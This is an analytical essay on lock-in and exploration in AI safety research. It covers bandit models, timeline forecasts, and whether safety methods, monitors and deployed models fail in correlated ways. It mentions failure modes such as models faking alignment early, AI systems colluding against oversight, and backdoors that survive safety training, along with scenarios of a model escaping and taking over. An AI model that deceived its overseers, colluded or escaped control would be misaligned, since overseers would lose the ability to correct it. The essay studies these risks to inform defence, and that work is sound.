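David warned that his keyboard story "does not establish how much of the world works this way". He was right to warn readers, because people tend to write about technologies that look like mistakes. Suppose 1,000 technologies have won their markets and 20 of them were serious errors. If historians write about all 20 errors and only one in 100 of the good choices, about two-thirds of the published cases will be errors, although only 2% of the winners were.

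The historical record can also undercount harmful lock-in. If people abandon a good technology very early, nobody learns how good it would have become, so the case is never recorded. Critics of the lock-in thesis can also lower the count by defining errors narrowly, as Liebowitz and Margolis do when they count only avoidable errors as market failures.

Experiments avoid part of this problem because the researcher knows which option is better. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan (2009) had subjects choose repeatedly between competing platforms and found that the subjects never got stuck on the worse one. Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their conclusion that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. But the subjects knew what each platform would pay them, so they only had to coordinate. People choosing a safety method have to coordinate without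 knowing which one is better.

A less famous case, but one of the best-documented errors, is the small coal wagon that British railways used until the middle of the 20th century. Puffert reports Peter Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a 24% annual return on the investment. Many wagons belonged to the coal mines, and the law made the railways carry them at set rates or compensate their owners. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. Another historian argued that small wagons suited customers who wanted small deliveries, but Scott found few such customers. After the government nationalized both industries in the late 1940s, replacement followed quickly. The rules made sense in the 19th century, when they protected the mines from the railways, but later helped keep an inferior technology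 in use.

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is evidence against too much variety. Rails, like fire hoses, have to connect, so it was better to agree on a slightly worse standard than to have none. The most common gauge comes from a mining tramway near Newcastle, and many engineers would now prefer a wider one. But Puffert considers the use of many gauges a much greater source of inefficiency than the choice of a narrow one. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s, and Spain would have to spend an estimated $5 billion to match its neighbors' gauge.

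Errors in these cases lasted longest where people had to change together or couldn't easily tell which option was better. For AI companies, the main difficulty is telling which method is safer. The cases suggest where to look for trouble, but they don't show how likely AI safety is to lock in to a worse method.

| Case | Was the winner worse? | Did early events decide it? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
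| QWERTY | Probably, by a few percent, after typewriters changed | Partly; it also suited the first machines | Yes, for about 130 years |
| VHS | No, for most buyers | Partly; longer tapes and more partners gave it the lead | Until DVDs replaced it |
| Light-water reactors | Unknown | Largely | Yes, since the 1960s |
| Chemical pest control | Not at first; later, in some places | Partly; neighbors' choices kept it in place | Until resistance forced local changes |
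| Amyloid hypothesis | Unknown; it was at least partly right | Partly; it also had the best genetic evidence | For more than 20 years, then less dominant |
| British coal wagons | Yes | Yes, through old ownership and rules | Until nationalization |

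## How much exploration is worth when time is short

Nobody can tell whether gas-cooled reactors would have beaten light-water ones, because nobody developed the two equally. Finding out would have meant spending money for years on a design that looked worse. AI laboratories face a similar choice with safety methods, and they may have much less time to use what they learn.

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) explains why organizations tend to explore too little. The benefits of exploitation usually come soon and predictably, and the people who did the work can see them, whereas the benefits of exploration come later and less reliably, and often go to somebody else. An organization that learns from its own experience therefore drifts toward exploitation, which makes it effective in the short run but can ruin it in the long run. March didn't think more exploration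 was always better, because an organization that only explores ends up with many half-developed ideas and isn't good at any of them.

### The two-armed bandit

Mathematicians study this choice with a model called the *two-armed bandit*, after an old name for slot machines. A gambler knows how often one machine pays out but can learn about the other only by playing it. Each play on the unfamiliar machine may win a prize, and it also gives the gambler information to use later.

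Suppose a developer uses one safety method in each round. The incumbent method succeeds half the time. A rival has a 30% chance of being a method that succeeds 80% of the time and a 70% chance of being one that succeeds 30% of the time. Its average success rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45, so a developer with one round left should use the incumbent.

Suppose the developer learns which kind the rival is after using it for five rounds. Each of these rounds yields 0.05 fewer successes on average than the incumbent would, for a total loss of 0.25. Afterwards the developer keeps the rival if it is good and returns to the incumbent if it isn't, for an average success rate of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59. That is 0.09 better than never exploring. At that rate, it takes three later rounds to make up the loss, so exploring is worthwhile only if there are eight or more rounds in total. With 20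 rounds, the net gain is 1.10 successes, even though the rival is probably worse.

The example is generous to exploration, because five trials wouldn't really settle the question. A good rival can fail twice in five attempts, and a poor one can succeed three times. If the developer makes the best possible use of five trials, the gain falls from 0.09 to about 0.06 for each later round, and exploring needs ten rounds to pay. However, a sensible developer would also stop early when the results were bad. Two failures at the start reduce the chance that the rival is good from 30% to about 3%. (Stopping early is also how people come to abandon a good method after bad luck, as in Cowan's model.)

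A more serious problem for AI safety is that a method's results on today's models may not carry over to later ones. Suppose there is an even chance that they do, and that otherwise the rival's quality on later models is drawn again with the same odds as before the trials. A rival that did well in the trials then has a 65% chance of being good when it matters. The gain from exploring falls to less than 0.04 for each later round, and the developer needs 12 rounds for exploring to be worthwhile. Doubts about today's evidence are a common reason for wanting several approaches, but they also make it less valuable to test those approaches on today's models.

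### When only the last choice counts

In this example, a success in the first round is worth as much as one in the last. Suppose instead that early failures do no lasting harm and only the final round counts. Five rounds of exploring, though weaker themselves, then raise the chance of success in the sixth from 50% to 59%, so six rounds are enough to make exploring worthwhile.

Most real situations are somewhere in between. In the example, exploring is worthwhile whenever the combined importance of the rounds after the test is more than about 2.8 times that of one round now. A final round three times as important as a present one would be enough on its own.

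Both versions describe part of AI safety. When a chatbot invents a medical fact or helps somebody break into an account, the harm is real whether it happens this year or next, so every round counts. The version with a decisive final round better fits an AI takeover, which might be irreversible. People who worry mainly about takeover should therefore want more exploration than a company would choose by counting its products' failures.

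But the developer won't know in advance which round is the last, and it could come in the middle of the test. If the developer in the example relies on the rival while testing it, exploring improves the odds only if each round has less than about a 19% chance of being the last. Laboratories can avoid most of this risk by testing the rival on research models while the incumbent protects the product. The test then takes staff and computing power, which is much easier to justify than making the product less safe.

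### Running rival projects at the same time

A research field can try several approaches at once, unlike a bandit player, who pulls one lever at a time. The economist Richard Nelson studied parallel projects for the US Air Force, which sometimes paid for competing designs of the same weapon. In this strategy, a sponsor starts several projects and uses early results to drop the weaker ones before the expensive stages begin. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, found the case for it clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

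This works only if the early stages substantially reduce the uncertainty. Some AI safety methods meet that condition. For example, a laboratory can try a new fine-tuning method on a small model in days. Debate is harder to test this way, because it may work only on large models.

Short timelines can be a reason to explore more methods at once, if there are enough people and computers to do it properly. Suppose three methods each have an independent 30% chance of working and each takes two years to test. Testing them one after another, and stopping when one works, takes 2.19 tests on average but may take six years. If all three are tested at once, the field runs 37% more tests but finishes in two years. The chance that at least one works is about 66% either way.

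Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, returned to Nelson's question and asked how many projects to support. More are worthwhile when the eventual benefits are larger and when each project is less likely to succeed, because a sponsor with one very promising project has little need for a backup. Suppose success is worth 20 times the cost of one project. If each project has a 60% chance of working, the best number to fund is three, and if each has a 10% chance, it is seven. But at 4%, even the first project costs more than it is worth. AE Studio's long shots could be worth more or less than they cost, since nobody knows their chances of success to within a factor of ten.

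The best-known program to pursue several approaches at once under time pressure is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its leaders didn't know in 1942 how best to produce the material for a bomb, so they pursued several ways of enriching uranium as well as reactors that made plutonium. They expected to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a gun. In 1944, measurements of reactor-made plutonium showed that such a bomb would start to react too early and fizzle. A small group had been working since 1943 on implosion, which compresses the plutonium with explosives, and the Los Alamos laboratory reorganized around that idea. It tested an implosion bomb successfully in July 1945.

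This is a good example of a cheap side project that saved the main one. But it is only one case, and people remember it because it worked. The project also had an enormous budget, and researchers learned from a measurement that the gun design would fail before anybody had relied on that design.

### Communities that agree too soon

Research fields have no single sponsor, so it matters how researchers influence each other. March simulated an organization whose members learn its official beliefs while the organization learns from whichever members are right more often than it is. The organization learned more when its members adopted the official beliefs slowly, because members with unusual but correct beliefs held on to them long enough for the organization to learn them.

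The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) found something similar in simulations of scientists. Each scientist chooses between a method whose success rate everybody knows and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. They use whichever looks better and share their results with the colleagues they are connected to. If the new method has a run of bad luck and every scientist sees it, they may all give up on the method, and then nobody produces the evidence that could correct them. When each scientist heard from only a few others, unlucky results reached fewer of them, and the community settled on the better method more often but took longer to do so.

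As a made-up example, suppose a community that shares everything has a 10% chance of wrongly abandoning the better method. If it splits into two halves that work separately, each half has less data and so has a 15% chance of making that mistake. But the chance that both make it is only about 2%, and if one half keeps using the better method, the other can eventually learn from its success.

Zollman (2010), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that stubbornness can have the same effect as limited communication, because scientists with strong initial opinions keep testing a method after a few bad results. Combining the two was worse than either alone, because stubborn scientists who rarely heard from each other stayed divided long after the evidence should have persuaded them. Zollman's real-world example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000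 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the early 1980s and turned out to be right.

These results give only weak support for keeping schools of AI safety research apart, because they depend on the simulations' settings. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied those settings and found that sparse communication helped only in a narrow range where learning was hard, with few scientists, little data for each, and two nearly equal methods. Outside that range, well-connected communities were about as reliable and reached the answer sooner. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that reducing communication is poor advice for real scientists. Pöyhönen (2017), using a different kind of model, also found that diversity among researchers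 helped only when the problem was difficult enough.

AI safety is plausibly in the difficult range in some respects. For example, few people work on Scientist AI, and one disappointing experiment could discourage most of them. But if one safety method is much better than another at preventing takeover, the methods aren't nearly equal, and the simulations give less reason for separation. The simulations also assume that anyone who uses a method finds out how often it works, and in AI safety they may not.

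Secrecy among AI companies doesn't provide Zollman's benefit either. The companies share few details of their training, but most of them use similar methods, so their secrecy preserves little variety. It would be better to share results freely and pay a few people to keep working on a method after others have lost interest. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, favor this kind of policy. They warn that mechanisms that keep scientists' approaches diverse can also delay agreement on a successful theory. Their more promising options include having funders coordinate research topics and requiring industry to share its research.

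### How many rounds are left

All these models depend on how much time remains, and forecasts of that time have recently become much shorter. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the detailed rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) in November. All of the group's forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

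Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. They calculated that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. They published the update quickly and warned that it might contain modeling errors. Their methods also produced different dates, ranging from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

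The group's forecasts moved a lot during the year:

- In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%.
- In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

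A forecast that can change this much in three months is a poor basis for an irreversible decision about research, in either direction.

Suppose a round of training and testing takes three months. About four rounds would fit between early December 2026 and the end of 2027. The five-round test in the bandit example wouldn't finish in time, so a developer who was sure of that deadline should use the incumbent.

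When the deadline is uncertain, starting a test now can be worthwhile even if it would lose successes under the shorter deadline. Suppose there is an even chance of having four rounds or 20, and every round counts equally. A developer who starts the test now loses 0.20 successes if there are four rounds and gains 1.10 if there are 20, for an average gain of 0.45. Waiting to start the test until a fifth round arrives avoids the loss, but it reduces the gain to 0.74 if there are 20 rounds and the average gain to 0.37.

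If only the final round counts, an early start matters less, because 20 rounds leave plenty of time for a test that begins in the fifth. An early start makes a difference if the final round falls between the sixth and the ninth, because a test that starts now would finish in time and one that starts in the fifth round wouldn't. With three-month rounds, the final round would then fall between about spring 2028 and early 2029. This is slightly later than the AI Futures Project now expects, but the group has been surprised before.

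The number of rounds is also partly a choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano wants to pause AI development until alignment and security are in much better shape, and that Lifland and colleagues want a pause or a substantial slowdown. A one-year pause in building more capable systems would turn four rounds into eight, just enough to make the five-round test worthwhile. This is part of a pause's value, but only if researchers use the extra time to explore.

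### What cheaper research changes

AI is shortening the time available but also speeding up research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents finished without help 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

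If agents let a laboratory finish the test in the bandit example in fewer rounds, exploring pays with a much closer deadline.

| Rounds needed to test the rival | Cost of the test | Fewest rounds in total for exploring to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 2 |

With four rounds left before the deadline, a two-round test is worth doing, but a five-round test isn't because it would finish too late. AI can make a slow test worth doing only if it shortens the test by a larger factor than it shortens the time left. If it halves both, a test that was too slow before is still too slow.

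METR measured Anthropic's acceleration on clearly defined tasks, and The Rundown AI notes that the gains may not extend to research with less clear goals. Much work on new safety methods is research of this kind. Researchers building a more capable model at least have a score to improve, but those testing whether a method prevents deception in a novel situation first have to decide what to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the AI abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

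Agents are also much better at some parts of research than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding, which is writing the software that runs a finished model. A laboratory that tries another way of fine-tuning a language model can keep most of its existing software, but one that builds a new kind of system probably has to write more of it, so the agents' weaknesses hinder it more.

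Choosing what to explore still depends heavily on people. OpenAI's researchers complained about AI agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". When asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited humans, but they said OpenAI's coding agent helped produce key insights for training the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. If agents make experiments easier to run but choose them badly, a field could run many more experiments and still explore only small variations on what it already does.

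Somebody also has to check the results. OpenAI published a large set of AI-written mathematical results on October 6 and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A reader or a proof checker can find such an error in mathematics, but there is often no equivalent check for a claim that a safety method works, so a mistaken claim could last much longer.

Automated research isn't cheap for everyone. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day at list prices. That is $600,000 over 250 working days, so a ten-person team would spend $6 million a year on agents. Leading laboratories can easily afford this, but most university groups and small non-profits can't. Without outside funding or free access, cheaper research will mainly help the companies that already rely on the incumbent method.

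If research will soon be much faster, it may make sense to wait. In the example, a developer who waited one round and could then finish the test in two more would have the answer after three rounds instead of five. This is a good reason to postpone routine experiments that agents will soon do well. It doesn't apply to work that takes time however capable the agents are, such as training people who can judge the results, or to work that laboratories need before they can trust the agents.

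### Anthropic's interpretability team

In December, Anthropic decided to favor interpretability work that would be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Shifting toward such work is the best strategy in the bandit model when the deadline moves closer. Eighteen months from that December is the middle of 2028, the latest date that the AI Futures Project's methods gave for a superhuman AI researcher. Work that takes longer could easily be finished too late.

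But the reasons Lindsey gives are mostly about present needs. Anthropic has to investigate why its models misbehaved and catch such behavior while it is happening, and reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to do this. Years of exploration had also shown the team that a complete account of a model's mechanisms was difficult to produce. Meanwhile, tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were making progress and had become the basis of monitors that Anthropic uses in production. Modest results after years of work are a reason to consider changing approach, however much time is left.

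Google DeepMind made a similar change a year earlier, well before the November forecasts, which also suggests that deadlines weren't the only cause. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, its team said it would work directly on problems that matter for making AGI go well, choose those where it had a comparative advantage, and measure its progress with experiments. That would be sensible even with decades to spare, because researchers had trouble telling whether their work was succeeding.

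Anthropic's change is only partly a move toward the incumbent. The team is still doing some basic research, and its monitors inspect a model's internal activity, which adds a different kind of check to methods that mostly look at what a model writes. Lindsey doesn't consider the monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Still, a company that wants more variety soon may get more of it from tools like these than from trying to understand the whole network.

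Leaving the long project to somebody else mainly harms the field. Each company has good reasons to do it, but when two of the leading teams do so within about a year, there may be nobody else with comparable models and staff. If the deadline turns out to be 2032 instead of 2027, a fuller understanding of neural networks could be very valuable, and the companies will have lost years of work on it. A government or charity could insure against this by paying a small group to continue and giving it access to large models. This would cost little compared with what the companies spend on AI research, and the companies wouldn't have to bet on a late deadline.

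## Whether different safety methods fail in different ways

An additional safety method adds protection only to the extent that it works where existing methods fail. A fuller understanding of neural networks, for example, would be most valuable if it caught problems that the companies' other checks miss.

Suppose a developer relies on two methods, and harm occurs only if both fail. If each fails with probability *p*, and the correlation between their failures is *r*, the chance that both fail is *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.1, this gives:

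| Correlation | Chance that the second method fails if the first has failed | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 32.5% | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 1 (always fail together) | 100% | 10% |

If the two methods' failures have a correlation of 0.5, adding the second cuts the risk by slightly less than half, whereas an equally reliable method with independent failures would cut it by nine-tenths. Even a method that failed 30% of the time would be better if its failures were independent, since both methods would then fail together only 3% of the time. Dung and Mai therefore think researchers should often prefer an unreliable but different method to a more reliable one that resembles what they already have.

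### Defense in depth

Dangerous industries routinely use several layers of protection. A nuclear plant has reliable equipment, as well as monitoring and emergency plans in case the equipment fails. The psychologist James Reason compared such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up.

The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes AI developers as adopting defense in depth, with safeguards during training, at deployment and afterwards. OpenAI lists this strategy among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind cites it in its plans against misuse.

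Layering safety methods is attractive because, if the methods fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply. In an example from Dung and Mai, ten independent methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, and nine would add no protection.

Even a rare shared weakness removes most of the benefit. Suppose each method still fails 10% of the time, but there is a 1% chance of a condition that makes them all fail. Three methods would then all fail about 1.1% of the time, and ten methods about 1.0%. Once a developer has a few methods, finding the shared weakness helps more than adding another method that has it.

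Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which different safety methods failed in the same way. The models had a "backdoor" that made them misbehave only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. RLHF, fine-tuning on examples of good behavior, and training against deliberate attacks could all fail to remove it, even in combination. These methods mostly correct behavior that developers can see, so they have little to correct when a model behaves well until an unknown trigger appears.

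### Seven methods and seven failure modes

A *failure mode* of a safety method is a situation that gives the method a real chance of failing. Some failure modes are specific to one method. Debate, for example, fails if people find falsehoods easier to believe than truths. Dung and Mai concentrated on seven more general conditions, because those could defeat several methods at once:

- **Unpaid safety tax:** developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of the method.
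- **Extreme capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities improve in sudden jumps.
- **Early deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to undermine a method that uses one system to oversee another.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
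- **Hard evaluation:** judging an answer isn't much easier than producing it.
- **Bad generalization:** what a model learned in alignment training leads to dangerous behavior in new situations.

In the table by Dung and Mai, "yes" means that the condition is a failure mode of the method.

| Method | Unpaid tax | Extreme capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalization |
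|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
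| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three cheapest ways to train a model, RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization, share almost all their failure modes. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have identical rows in the table, and RLHF differs only in that it is safe from collusion, because people provide the feedback. A laboratory that adds AI feedback to RLHF can cover more situations at lower cost, but on this analysis it gains little protection against the conditions in the table.

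Dung and Mai argue that RLHF breaks down at very high capability because people can't reward true statements if they can't tell which ones are true. They say weak-to-strong generalization and AI feedback need a supervisor that isn't too far behind the model, so a sudden jump in the model's ability could make both fail. Even debate probably has a limit if the judge is human, just as gorillas couldn't judge a debate between people. Debate does better against deception because one debater can expose the other, but that protection disappears if the two collude.

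Researchers apply representation engineering after a model has acquired its abilities, so a model that was already deceptive might trick them. But they could probably use it to suppress the internal "personas" that seem to cause emergent misalignment. Scientist AI avoids several of the conditions for failure because, if the design works, the system has no goals of its own to hide. Iterated amplification teaches a model its skills without pretraining, the stage where emergent misalignment seems to start.

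These entries are judgments, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Some entries also conflict with their own explanations:

- Their table lists extreme capability as unclear for Scientist AI, but their text calls it a failure mode. They reason that a sufficiently capable system might become an agent anyway, or do harm by manipulating people.
- Their table clears iterated amplification of early deception and collusion, but their text accepts that the AI systems working on its subtasks may be prone to both.
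- Both the table and the explanation count bad generalization against representation engineering, but the closing discussion leaves it out.

The conflicts between the table and the text weaken the claim that more independent methods carry a high safety tax. Iterated amplification has two failure modes in the table but four in the text, and four is not especially few. Representation engineering is an exception to the claim, with two failure modes in both places and a low safety tax. The claim therefore depends mostly on Scientist AI.

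One might also question Dung and Mai's claim that Scientist AI is safe from bad generalization because it doesn't rely on alignment training. Scientist AI's Predictor still has to generalize, and its errors could be dangerous if people used it to approve another system's actions.

Two methods can also share a failure mode without always failing together. Suppose a dangerous condition has a 20% chance of arising, and each method then has an independent 50% chance of failing. Each method fails 10% of the time overall, and both fail 5% of the time. Adding the second method is worthwhile because it halves the risk, but if its failures were completely independent of the first method's, both would fail only 1% of the time. Developers can't learn from the table how often two methods would fail together, because it records only whether a method might fail in a condition, not how often.

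Dung and Mai recommend that publicly funded projects work on Scientist AI, because private companies are unlikely to accept its safety tax. They also want more research on fitting debate into today's training sequence, since debate and representation engineering together cover nearly every condition. Finally, they call for more work on generalization, which threatens every method in the table except Scientist AI.

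The table leaves out monitoring, safety evaluations and most other protections that developers add after training. These work differently from training methods and could be more independent of them, so the laboratories' full sets of safety methods may be less correlated than the table suggests.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers tested a similar hope decades ago. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. Airbus used a two-version system to control the slats and flaps of its A310. If the two programs disagreed, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures. Both arrangements depend on separate teams rarely making the same mistake.

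Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

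Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. Given each program's failure rate, about 126 such tests would be expected if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

One common mistake involved deciding whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, so some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody. Shared teaching can't be the whole explanation for the common mistakes, because all the ones Knight and Leveson had analyzed appeared at both universities.

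The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson also said that redundancy might still help, though less than independence would predict. No more than eight programs ever failed together, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time, but almost nobody can afford 27 versions of a program.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) says the result "is not absolute" and cites later work that used tens of thousands of human-written programs to study how much pairs of programs help.

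Developers can't easily test whether the safeguards in a very reliable system fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in a thousand uses. If they fail independently, both will fail together once in a million uses, and confirming a rate that low takes about three million trials without a joint failure. A developer that multiplies the two rates without running those trials is assuming that the safeguards fail independently.

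### Language models that make the same mistakes

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. Five agent systems, running 23 models, wrote programs from the original specification in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

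Many of the programs made the same geometrical error. They had to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, but they used the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. Using different programming languages didn't prevent shared failures, since more than half of the pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

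Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a voting group of three failed 131 times. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and any two sound partners could outvote it. When programs and groups are each ranked from fewest failures to most, the single program at the 95th percentile failed 429 times and the group at the 95th percentile failed 419 times. Voting therefore protects well against one unusually bad program but poorly against a mistake that many programs share.

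*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was 24%. Asking a model to be more creative made almost no difference.

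The programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest inputs a problem allowed, so measurements in ordinary conditions may overstate how well safety layers will work in unusual ones. The best pair of models was also less accurate than the best single model (97% versus 98%), so adding a weaker model can make a system worse if that model gets a vote. A safety stack in which any layer can block an action doesn't have this problem, although it will block more harmless actions.

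Better models may not fail more independently of each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

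Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. The graders scored models less accurate than themselves too highly, because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer. A laboratory that uses one model to give feedback to another, or to monitor it, could have the same problem, because a monitor that misses the same dangers as the model it checks will approve dangerous outputs.

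Forecasting gives a similar result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, but that range comes from earlier research, so some of the difference may be due to the questions, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

All of this evidence is about mistakes in answering questions or writing code. It applies fairly directly to AI monitors, since a monitor that misses a dangerous action has made a mistake of judgment. It is only indirect evidence about whether two models would both have dangerous goals. They might, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods, but nobody has measured how strongly such goals correlate across models.

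The measurement closest to a real safety stack suggests that adding a different kind of check helps more than adding another model. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that two AI checkers that each missed about 10% of dangerous actions missed about 5% when combined, while a fixed list of rules combined with one AI checker missed only about 1%. The formula gives similar values for correlations of 0.5 and 0, respectively. The tests did not include an attacker who adapted to the defenses, and the advantage could shrink against a determined attacker who looked for an action that gets past both layers.

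A developer that wants safety layers that fail independently should look first at what each one depends on. Two models that read the same text both depend on a language model's judgment. A limit on which files an agent can open does not depend on that judgment, and a monitor that inspects a model's internal activity uses evidence other than the text.

### Variety in research and variety in deployment

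Variety among deployed systems works differently from variety among the protections around one system, because each additional system can itself fail. Suppose five systems are deployed, each with a 10% chance of failing. They might be independent, identical, or partly similar. In the partly similar case, there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes all five fail, and enough separate risk to bring each system's total to 10%.

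| | Independent systems | Partly similar systems | Identical systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| At least two fail | 8.1% | 7.4% | 10% |
| At least three fail | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
| All five fail | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |

Identical systems are safest only if a single failure is enough for disaster. If disaster requires at least two failures, independent systems are slightly safer than identical ones, and their advantage grows quickly as the number of failures required rises. The average number of failures is 0.5 in every column, so variety makes no difference to harms that add up, such as wrong answers to customers.

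Whether one failure is enough for a takeover depends on what the other systems and their owners can do. A model that escapes and gains power faster than anyone can respond might succeed without help from other models. But if the other companies' models are still trustworthy, people could use them to find the escaped copy and repair the damage. That would be much harder if every company's model had the same flaw. Someone who expects a fast, decisive takeover therefore has more reason to want deployed systems to be similar than someone who expects a long struggle with many chances to recover.

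The forum post *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* argues that if later systems closely resemble the first very advanced one, they are likely to share its alignment or misalignment. Developers then have a strong reason to concentrate on aligning the first. If later systems differ from it, each needs its own evidence of alignment.

Real deployments are probably closest to the partly similar case, since the leading companies' methods are alike but not identical. Partly similar systems have more separate points of failure than identical ones, and are much more likely to all fail together than independent ones. Buying from different suppliers doesn't guarantee independence. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each ranked job applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared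 with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent.

Research avoids most of this trade-off. Studying a method adds little risk while no product depends on it, and it gives developers another option. Suppose five methods each have an independent 10% chance of being fatally flawed. If tests could reliably identify the flawed ones, every company could deploy the same sound method unless all five were flawed, which has a 0.001% chance. If tests revealed nothing, having four more methods would not help companies choose, and the one they all deployed would still have a 10% chance of being fatally flawed.

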